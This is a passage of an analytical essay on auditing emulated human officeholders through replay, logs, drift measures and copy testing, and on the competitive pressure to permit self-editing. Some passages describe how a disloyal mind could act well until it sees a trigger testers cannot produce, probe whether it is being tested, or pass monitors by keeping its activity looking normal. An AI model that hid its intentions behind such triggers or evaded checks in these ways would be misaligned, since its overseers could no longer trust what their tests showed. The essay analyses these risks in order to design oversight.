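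In *SciCheck*, the verifier waits until the scientist has committed to her results, then uses a newly generated random number to choose which stretches to rerun. The scientist can then delete the rest, which saves storage. To replay an hour of the minister's life, auditors need her state at the start of that hour. At 3 petabytes each, the states for every hour of a four-year term would fill more than 100,000 petabytes. If the auditors drew each day's hours at midnight, the operators would need to store only about 24 states at a time, plus the ones selected.

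Screening methods that take less computation have a serious gap. Before rerunning anything, Nguyen and colleagues compare statistics from the scientist's run with those of an honest one. This exposes strong tampering that affects every step of training, but a fabricated run that copies genuine statistics looks as normal as an honest run and can be caught only by rerunning it. Even on tiny networks, with at most half a million parameters, the system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Software that watched the minister's brain activity for anything unusual might similarly miss an edit that left the activity looking normal.

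Auditors can check the minister's entire four-year term by replaying it, which takes roughly as much computing as running her the first time. The replay needn't take another four years, because auditors who have her saved state from the start of every month can replay all 48 months at once on separate machines.

Replay may also be morally objectionable. If two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, then replaying the week an officeholder's husband died would make someone go through that grief again. Someone who thinks an exact repetition adds no new experience would worry only about the expense. Since nobody can settle the question, auditors have a reason not to replay more than they need.

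For a powerful post, a sensible compromise might be to replay every hour in which engineers had access, plus a random few per cent of the rest, and to keep the first snapshot and the complete log. If both records survive and the emulation is exactly reproducible, a court could order a full replay later. A minister thinking of editing herself would know that a future court might detect an edit the random checks had missed.

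### Whether her values have changed

An emulated minister's values may have changed during her term even if auditors replay all of it and every hour matches. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction keeps data and calculations free of faults but can't prevent changes that come from processing information correctly. Replay has the same limit. If the minister grew callous from reading casualty reports, a perfect replay would produce the same callousness.

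The essay suggests three signs that a mind's values have drifted after it learned something new. The first is an open contradiction. If the minister wrote on her first day that she would never bomb a hospital and now wants to bomb one, any sensible person can see the conflict. This sign is the most useful of the three because checking it doesn't require running a copy of her, but it only covers principles she wrote down.

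The second sign is that an earlier version of the officeholder, shown a short, accurate summary of what she now wants, feels sure she has broken a rule that the earlier version never wanted broken. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier version object. This search seems unfair to a human being, because almost anyone who has learned a lot in three years could be described in some true sentence that would shock her younger self, especially if a machine looked for the most shocking one.

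The third sign is that her judgement depends on something she would consider irrelevant, such as the order in which she hears the arguments. Testers could brief several copies of her with the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. But ordinary people are often swayed by what they hear first, so if the copies disagreed, testers would have to repeat the experiment on her first-day snapshot to find out whether she had always been like that.

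The essay acknowledges that whether a change is drift or a proper response to new information depends on the original goal. An institution with a written mission can sometimes settle this by consulting the text. But the committee that appointed the minister approved a whole person rather than a written mission, and expected her to learn.

### Testing copies and reading a mind

*AGI and Lock-in* also describes how an institution might test a digital mind's loyalty directly. The simplest way is to put a copy in a simulated situation that matters and watch what it does. For the minister, testers might simulate a border clash and see whether the copy escalates. They could then run a copy of her first-day snapshot through the same clash and compare the two. Testers about as capable as the person they were testing should be able to spot most clues that would reveal the simulation.

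Some situations are too hard to stage in a test. A friendship that took twenty years to develop would be very expensive to simulate. The essay also considers inputs that are easy to recognise but nearly impossible to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. A disloyal mind could decide to behave well until it saw those factors, and testers who couldn't compute them could never trigger the bad behaviour. Similarly, a minister might behave well until she received a password known only to her fellow plotters. As a partial remedy, the essay proposes supervising a mind closely whenever it meets something that testers couldn't have shown it.

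Reading the mind's internal states might catch what staged tests miss. It is a warning sign if a copy keeps trying to work out whether it is being tested. Testers might even change the copy's beliefs so that it feels certain nobody is testing it. The essay describes a thought experiment in which testers study a human being using unlimited digital copies. They could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, some in very stressful conditions. They could also give copies drugs, adjust their brain chemistry or leave them for years in different surroundings, while software monitored their brain activity for signs of lying. According to the essay, this should give an excellent understanding of what the person wants.

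That may well be true, but the essay expresses much less confidence that anyone will be able to read goals directly from the workings of a complex mind. It expresses more hope for institutions that design their AI systems partly to be readable, though nobody designed the minister's brain that way.

Even if such tests worked, a decent government couldn't use most of them, because every copy in those thousands of conversations would be the minister, frightened or drugged. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems with human minds, but describes them anyway, partly because unscrupulous rulers might not care. It would usually be better to question the minister herself and accept that she might put on an act.

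### Attempts to measure drift in software agents

Researchers have had some practice with this problem in AI agents that can revise their own instructions and memories. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "identity hash", which averages an agent's behaviour over a standard set of questions and hashes the result, H(A) = hash(E[B(x)]), where B(x) is the agent's behaviour on question x. Unlike a hash of the stored state, this could stay the same while the agent learns, as long as it behaves the same way.

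The idea has problems when applied to a person. An ordinary hash would change completely with any small difference in the average, so it couldn't distinguish the effects of a bad night's sleep from the loss of her conscience. Averaging could also hide one terrible answer among a thousand good ones. Measuring the size of the difference would be more helpful. Linssen and Koene propose testing how closely an emulation matches its original across a wide range of skills, though they find it hard to define a single overall score. Auditors could use similar tests to compare the minister with how she was on her first day.

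*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) tracked what agents wrote about their own values. The study placed 25 characters, all played by the same language model, in a simulated desert where they had to find water to survive. Each character had a permanent copy of its original values and moral limits, and a second copy that it could rewrite when it reflected on its memories. The program saved the second copy at fixed intervals, whether or not the character had just changed it. Auditors should do the same, because a minister who could choose when to be examined might pick a time when the results would look good.

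Such measurements can easily mislead. In one run by Ng and colleagues, the most ruthless characters gained a net nine moral limits, which suggested that hardship had improved them. After merging paraphrases and sorting the remaining limits, the researchers found a net gain of only one that protected anyone else. They warn that a changed self-description doesn't show that an agent's underlying values or conduct have changed. By the same reasoning, a minister's statement that she still believes in restraint is weak evidence that she does. The researchers used only one model and a few runs, and just eight of the 75 character histories in their second study included any revision.

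Tallam followed up the experiment in which an agent kept much of its edited style after its original self-description was restored. The follow-up used two small models from different companies and measured how far their answers moved from a baseline, without using another model as a judge. After the original description was restored, the answers were still almost 80% as far from the baseline, on the measure based on meaning, as they had been with the edited description and added memories. But the edited description without the added memories had moved the answers about as far. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the memories preserved the edit or these models respond strongly to any change in their instructions.

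Tallam also argues that overseers should track an agent's overall change over time, because a series of small, reasonable changes can add up to a change nobody approved. If overseers watch only the parts that are easy to read, harmful changes may shift to the parts they don't watch. An auditor who judged the minister only by her speeches might miss harmful changes elsewhere in her mind.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly summarise their own memories and lose a little accuracy each time. It measures this loss as the distance between an agent's current memory and a reference record of the truth, and notes that biased memories can lead an agent to depart from its original instructions. The minister's log could serve as such a reference for facts. Auditors could use it to check whether she remembers a meeting as it happened, and they might worry if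 she increasingly recalled every dispute in her own favour. They would have no similar reference for what she ought to care about.

Logs may be more useful for studying a change that everyone knows about. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records each change an agent makes to its own rules, so that people can run the agent as it was before the change and see where its behaviour diverges. The paper suggests this use but doesn't test it. After treating the minister's depression, doctors might want to try it by running her untreated state through recordings of the same meetings. Apart from the objection to keeping a copy ill, the comparison would stop working once the untreated minister said something different, because the recorded officials would then be answering a remark she hadn't made.

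### What no record can show

Even a complete and accurate log starts only at the first snapshot. If the officeholder's makers had already shaped her to obey them, as the engineers did with Emma, every hour since could still match perfectly in a replay. The committee would need the history of her mind before she took office, which a replay can't supply if nobody recorded it.

A log also covers only the machines that people know about. If a hidden copy of a minister in another data centre makes the real decisions and the official minister signs whatever it sends her, her log may show no violations. Auditors might notice that she never disagrees with one particular adviser, but this would be weak evidence, because many unedited ministers have also depended on one adviser.

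Replay won't detect an environment that someone has designed to change the officeholder, because every hour she spent in it would replay correctly. But the log would contain everything she saw, so investigators could search it for signs of manipulation and ask who designed the environment.

Logs also cannot show whether a change in an emulated officeholder's views was for the better. Auditors may be able to trace her harsher policy on refugees to forty briefings and a riot, and find no edits to her mind. Her supporters will say that she learned from events, and her opponents will say that office corrupted her. Parliament and voters should settle that disagreement.

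### The privacy of a recorded mind

The log needed for replay would be far more intrusive than a diary or wiretap. With the officeholder's first snapshot and a complete record of her inputs, someone could recreate any moment of her term and examine what she thought but didn't say, including her grief, her opinion of her colleagues, her sexual thoughts and her first thoughts on every decision. A thief could also run a copy of her, question it for as long as he liked and practise manipulating it. The log would also contain the words of everyone who spoke to her, including constituents, foreign diplomats and her own children.

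*NovaFabric*, software for AI agents, removes passwords and similar credentials from a record and adds a signed statement that it has done so, without revealing what they were. With its corrected rules, it removed all 14 types of credential that Seyedkazemi Ardebili had planted and left all nine harmless decoys in place. This approach won't work for the minister's log, because everything she hears leaves some trace in her brain. If the recorder deleted an hour with her doctor, auditors could no longer replay that hour. If private hours were exempt from checking, a dishonest engineer would know exactly when to make the edit.

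A better approach is to limit what auditors learn. They could publish the hashes, which reveal nothing useful about her thoughts, and keep the snapshot and log encrypted under a key split between several bodies. The replay could run on a sealed machine that reports only whether an hour matched. If an hour didn't match, a judge could let investigators open only that hour. Arranging the hashes in a tree, as in *SciCheck*, would let investigators check one piece of the record against a published hash without seeing the rest.

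These protections depend on the machine being as sealed as its makers claim, and the chips that run it have the same physical weaknesses as those that run the minister. They also conflict with keeping evidence for a later court. Destroying the log when she leaves office would prevent anyone from investigating a suspicion that arises the following year, but keeping it for ever could let a future government search the mind of a political opponent. The state would limit both dangers by keeping the log for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then destroying it in front of witnesses from rival parties.

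Even if the record were well protected, an emulated officeholder would live for years knowing that a complete record of her mind existed. Biological ministers accept searches of their emails and bank accounts, but nobody has ever had to let the state store the means of reconstructing their thoughts. Requiring this of someone who commands an army might be reasonable if she could refuse the post. But requiring it of emulated people who hold no office would give the state a powerful tool for tyranny.

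## Whether enhancement pressure would erode the rule

A country might repeal the ban even if auditors had checked every hour of a minister's term and found no forbidden edits. This could happen if a rival's ministers and commanders had begun to edit themselves and seemed to govern or fight better as a result.

### Why competitors might accept dangerous edits

Shulman gives a reason to expect this, although he writes about emulated workers, not officials. A laboratory could cheaply try out edits on thousands or millions of copies of one person. He expects most of the copies to end up impaired or mentally ill, but a few might work better. The laboratory could then delete the others and use the best as the template for the next round.

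Useful changes to emulated minds would then spread. Some would work only on copies of the person they were tested on, but others would work on unrelated people. Employers could keep copying workers until wages fell to roughly the cost of the computers that run them. A worker earning that wage would have no money left over, so even a modestly more productive line of copies could outbid her for hardware.

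Some edits might raise a person's output but increase their risk of insanity or change what they care about. A firm that refused such edits would lose business to firms that accepted them, so competition could push nearly everyone into taking the risk.

A government could forbid emulated officeholders from editing their own minds, but the rule would slow its economic growth. Shulman thinks an economy of emulated workers might double every few weeks, so small differences in growth rate would compound quickly. If two economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks while its more cautious rival takes five, the first would be about six times as large after a year (2^13 / 2^10.4 ≈ 6). The cautious state might abandon its rules to avoid falling behind, or the larger one might impose its own values by force.

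Shulman draws on Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which Bostrom considers what would be left of human life after a long period of such competition. Bostrom worried that happiness, humour and even conscious experience would last only as long as they helped their owners to compete. He thought that preventing their loss might require a worldwide authority strong enough to restrain everyone. Sotala argues similarly in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) that if you don't strip down your own mind, "then someone else will". He gives the example of Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that shed the parts it didn't need in the laboratory, copied itself faster and displaced the original.

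It is less clear that this pressure would reach ministers, since no market bids down their wages. The ban also covers very few people, so a state could apply it to a thousand officials, let millions of emulated workers edit themselves, and keep most of the growth that Shulman's argument depends on. The state would lose only what those officials might have achieved by enhancing themselves.

The pressure to edit an officeholder's mind would depend on the office, because Shulman's experiments work best where someone can score the results quickly. A laboratory could run ten thousand edited copies of a commander through a simulated battle and identify the best one the same day. It could not score copies of a finance minister that quickly, because a minister's mistakes may take a decade to show. The pressure would therefore probably be greatest on military posts, where a mistake about an edit could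 also do the most harm.

### Hanson's doubts

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered that investors might use drugs or even torture to change an emulated worker's values, restarting her from the same point each time until something worked. He didn't recommend this, but he thought that if it was effective, "someone somewhere would likely use" it. He also suspected that nobody would need to, because people's values already vary so much that investors could choose workers with the ones they wanted.

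A government that wants a defence minister with no fear of conflict could appoint someone who never had that fear, instead of editing it out of a sitting minister. The ban allows this, and the committee would at least be questioning the mind that was going to govern. A large supply of candidates should therefore reduce some of the pressure to weaken the ban, though it wouldn't help a state that wants abilities no human has ever had.

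Shulman also predicts that competition will favour self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls "superorganisms". Hanson disputes this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that evolution and human organisations both produce much more shared loyalty within a body or a team than across a species or a nation. He adds that keeping everyone's values the same may be hard, because people adapt to different jobs and there may be no known way to merge what they have learned. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values.

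That reply addresses superorganisms and leaves the argument about risky edits largely intact. However, Hanson expects that pushing human minds further towards perfect loyalty would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genes and culture have been shaping them for teamwork for a very long time. If most edits involve a similar trade-off, a state that allows them will gain less than its rivals fear. Nobody knows whether they do, since skull size and food supply limited evolution but wouldn't limit an engineer with a data centre.

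Contracts are also less useful between governments than between firms. A firm can sue a partner who breaks an agreement, but a state that catches its rival's ministers editing themselves may have no court that can make the rival stop.

### Two states and a ban

A simple game shows how much enforcement such an agreement would need. Two states each decide whether to keep the ban, and the invented numbers show how well each one does. Their order reflects the worry that each state does best if it alone breaks the ban, and that both do worse if both break it than if both keep it.

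| | The other state keeps the ban | The other state breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the ban** | 3 | 1 |
| **Break it** | 4 | 2 |

Without enforcement, each state does better by breaking the ban. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state complies, and 2 instead of 1 if the other state breaks the ban too. Both therefore break it and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had complied.

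Suppose inspectors catch a state that breaks the ban with probability d, and other countries then impose a penalty s. Breaking the ban against a state that keeps it is worth 4 − ds on average, while keeping it is worth 3. Keeping it is therefore at least as good when ds is at least 1. With a penalty of 5, inspectors need to catch at least one breach in five (d = 0.2). If they relied on replaying random hours of a minister's term, and she made only one edit, they would have to replay a fifth of the term. That would cost roughly $280 million for each of the first emulated ministers.

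The rule becomes harder to enforce as the payoff from breaking it grows. If engineers discover an edit that raises the breaker's payoff from 4 to 8, the condition becomes 8 − 5d ≤ 3, so d has to be 1. The same penalty would then deter a breach only if inspectors were certain to catch it. A treaty that had worked for twenty years could fail within months of a laboratory result, even if the inspectors and governments were as good as before.

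States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can also enforce the ban by threatening to drop it if the other side does. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, and suppose each side discovers a breach after one period. A state that keeps the ban gets 3 in every period, while a state that breaks it gets 4 once and 2 in every later period. Keeping the ban is at least as good if w is at least 1/2. If the first gain is 8 instead of 4, w must be at least 5/6. The threat doesn't work if the first gain is decisive. Shulman thinks a large enough lead might let one power disarm the others, which then couldn't retaliate.

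The penalty also depends on someone's willingness to impose it. If both states have already broken the ban, neither has much standing to punish the other, and each would still lose by returning to it alone (a payoff of 1 instead of 2). So the ban could be stable while everyone kept it but very hard to restore once broken.

Shulman proposes joint inspection as a remedy. Two states that distrust each other would form teams from copies of people each side trusts. Each team would run inside a program that had publicly readable code and protected the members from tampering. All members would see the same incoming data, and each could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass hidden information. Operators would regularly return the team to a saved state so that it forgot what it had seen.

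A team like this could examine a minister's records and publish only whether she had kept the rule, which would address a government's fear of exposing its secrets. But an inspector with power over foreign ministers is an officeholder too, and the ban forbids resetting an officeholder to an old snapshot. The treaty would need an exception for inspectors, or the states would have to use biological inspectors and find another way to guard their secrets. Shulman also points out that governments could use such methods on a larger scale to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Inspectors who check only for edits to officeholders, and can't order anything else, would be a much smaller risk.

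### A series of weak pills

A government under pressure is more likely to allow one small edit, and then another, than to repeal the whole ban at once. Scott Alexander explains in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* why this can lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen at the start.

He returns to Gandhi, who refused the pill that would make him a murderer because murder went against his present goals. This time someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He could give the money to charity and would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, so he accepts. Suppose he would be content to take five such pills and no more. After the fifth, a slightly less peaceful Gandhi decides about the sixth, and he is also content to lose five more points. That leaves him with 90% of his original reluctance, and the next Gandhi reasons the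 same way. After twenty rounds of five pills he has no reluctance left, although no version of him agreed to lose more than five points.

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit before he starts. He might give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The limit of five is arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, taking a sixth pill means losing those possessions as well as another point of pacifism. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a conspicuous point when they have no other way to agree.

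He says a slope of this kind exists wherever a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. Edits to officeholders could do that in two ways. The edited minister will judge the next request by her new standards. The public's standards will change too, because once half the cabinet has sharper memories, a minister with an ordinary one may look negligent. A board that decides each case on its merits will compare the next small edit with last year's cabinet instead of with the people voters first approved.

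A ban on all enhancement helps because it changes the question the board has to answer. A board that asks whether a 1% change is worth a large benefit will often say yes, and may be right each time. If the law forbids all direct edits except restoration after damage or illness, the board has to ask whether the benefit justifies giving up the ban, with no obvious place to stop afterwards. "No enhancement" is also easier to defend than "no enhancement above 3%", since nobody could explain why 4% would be so much worse than 3%.

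A rule can survive an exception. Alexander notes that several European countries have long banned Holocaust denial without going on to ban other opinions, perhaps because tradition has made that exception to free speech a stable stopping point. An exception for treating illness might become stable in the same way if doctors and courts kept it narrow for a generation.

But a fence fails if the people it restrains control it. Gandhi's friend has to be willing to destroy the possessions, and he must not be taking the pills himself. Members of a medical board who had edited away some of their own caution would be bad at protecting a minister's caution. The fence also fails if the reward for crossing it grows. Gandhi is offered the same million dollars each time, but for a government losing a war, the reward might be survival.

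The ban also doesn't cover edits made between terms. A minister could leave office, have a small edit, win a new term, and do the same again four years later. Each committee might approve her because she differed only slightly from the version the previous committee had approved. Each committee should also compare her with who she was when she first took office.

### Soldiers' stimulants and athletes' drugs

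Armies have already faced a mild version of this pressure. In the Second World War, German troops took methamphetamine, sold as Pervitin, while British and American forces used Benzedrine, an amphetamine. In a 2011 article, the historian Nicolas Rasmussen found that the Allies used amphetamine less because of evidence that it improved performance than because of its effects on mood. Commanders liked the confidence, aggression and high morale it produced. A drug that armies issued against tiredness also changed how soldiers felt about fighting, and an edit to an officeholder's alertness might likewise change their attitudes.

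Later trials found benefits, mostly for people who had missed a lot of sleep. John Caldwell and colleagues kept US Army helicopter pilots awake for about forty hours and tested them in a simulator. The pilots flew better on dextroamphetamine or modafinil than on a placebo, though modafinil made some of them dizzy and sick. The groups were small, and the drugs mainly restored abilities that exhaustion had reduced.

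In a 1997 study with a more worrying result, Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau kept 41 people awake for 64 hours and asked them to judge their own performance on mental tasks. Those who took modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, particularly two to four hours after a dose. Those who took amphetamine didn't show the same overconfidence. If a simple drug can improve performance while weakening someone's judgement of it, an edited commander's report that he feels sharper is poor evidence that the edit was safe.

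The US Air Force has also shown how an enhancement can be voluntary in name only. In April 2002 an American pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four. His lawyers argued that the drug might have affected his judgement, while the Air Force blamed his failure to follow procedure. The consent form for the pills said that taking them was voluntary, but it also warned that a commander could declare a pilot unfit for a mission if he refused.

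Armies haven't raced towards ever stronger drugs. Germany put Pervitin under stricter legal control in 1941, after doctors grew worried about addiction and side effects, though soldiers went on using it. A state has its own reasons to avoid an enhancement that visibly damages its commanders. It would have less reason to avoid an edit whose harm fell on foreigners or took years to appear.

Sport resembles the two-state game more closely, because the competitors have agreed to a ban and inspectors test them. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships with a method that conceals individual answers, and in 2018 they estimated that about 44% had doped in the year before the survey. About 0.5% of biological tests at the event were positive. The survey may overstate doping, since some athletes could have misunderstood its questions, and most would have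 faced other tests that year, which could have caught more of them. But if inspectors caught only about one cheat in ninety, the penalty would have to be about ninety times the gain from cheating to meet the game's condition.

The 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi showed the risk of letting a government run inspections of its own people. Richard McLaren, who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency, found that Russian officials had passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall and replaced them with clean ones. A government that housed both its emulated ministers and the laboratory that audited them would have a similar opportunity to tamper with the evidence.

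Sports bodies have kept their bans on doping for decades despite cheating. Testing forces cheats to use smaller doses and hide their doping, and honest athletes still have a rule to appeal to. A ban on self-editing could likewise survive a good deal of cheating. Repeal is a greater danger than cheating, because officeholders would no longer need to keep their edits small or secret.

### A company that loosened its own limit

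The AI company Anthropic recently relaxed a self-imposed limit because of competitors. In 2023 it said it would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy that replaced this one in February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and several of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs.

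The company's main reason is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful one stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the highest standards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

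Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, objects in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to treating a responsible scaling policy as a way for the company to bind itself in advance. He thinks that when a field changes quickly, a rigid promise can force people to do the wrong thing. He also says the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences.

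Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he prefers an open change to a silent breach. Williams and Freund fear in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and on balance they prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't have kept.

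The limit had been weakening for some time. As Williams and Freund describe, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also allowed it if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if the company is well ahead. Each change had reasons, but together they made looser restrictions the normal case rather than a rare exception.

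Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and its own board could change it. A law on officeholders would be harder to amend and would have a clearer threshold. Anthropic says that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen when it relaxed the policy. A government might have a similar motive for relaxing its ban if it expects a rival government to start editing its own ministers and doesn't want to be caught unprepared.

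A state could make its ban conditional from the beginning, promising to keep it as long as its rivals kept theirs. That would be more believable than an unconditional promise, and it resembles the strategy that works in the repeated game. But somebody would have to decide whether the rivals had cheated. Evidence that a rival's minister had edited their own mind would usually be thin, and the people weighing it might include ministers who wanted to edit theirs. The decision should therefore belong to a body whose members would gain nothing if the ban collapsed.

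### Whether advisers could take the strain

A minister barred from editing her own mind could rely on enhanced advisers or AI systems for the memory, speed and calculation that a rival country's minister gets from edits. If that worked well enough, her country would lose little by keeping the ban.

Hanson expected biological people to keep basically the same motives and abilities, with computer agents and stores of information wrapped around their brains. He assumed human-level AI would remain very hard to build, so the tools could do much less without the person. If capable AI arrives before emulation, as many people now expect, the tools may do most of the work and the person may add little.

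The minister could also get help from copies of herself, each started from a snapshot of her at her most productive and deleted after one short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for work that takes less than an hour. This wouldn't edit anyone's mind, and if the copies only draft papers while the minister decides, none of them holds her office. But deleting them raises the same objection as deleting a copy used to test a treatment.

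Advisers can make up for a minister's limited memory or speed more easily than for a lack of courage. An adviser can recall every clause of a treaty or check a budget overnight, and the minister can test the result by asking questions. If her fear of conflict makes her give way in negotiations, an adviser can tell her to stand firm, but she still has to do it. If she sent a fearless deputy instead, the deputy's temperament would shape the treaty.

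An officeholder can lose power to her advisers when they bring her more recommendations than she can review. If they bring her 200 in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she will accept most of them unread or barely read. She could run faster within the legal limit, but so could her advisers. If one of them has edited away his own doubts, his state of mind may affect the country more than hers does. No committee has questioned him, and the ban, read literally, doesn't apply to him because he only gives advice.

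The law could respond by applying the ban to whoever really makes the decisions. An adviser whose recommendations take effect unless the minister objects is exercising her powers, so he should come under the ban and face the same questioning before appointment. An adviser who sets out options and leaves the choice to her could remain free to edit himself. For the choice to be really hers, she would need advisers from competing sources, enough time for important decisions, and reasons she could check for herself. The state would have to accept fewer decisions each day.

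A judge or a finance minister could probably accept the delay of working through an adviser. Days or weeks usually matter less in their work than getting the answer right, and they can insist on understanding the advice before they act on it. A commander often has less time. If enemy systems choose targets in seconds, an unedited commander may lose the battle by checking each recommendation, but if he approves them all, the adviser is making the decisions. His country could then keep the ban in full and publish a perfect record of his mind while a mind that nobody had approved ran the war.
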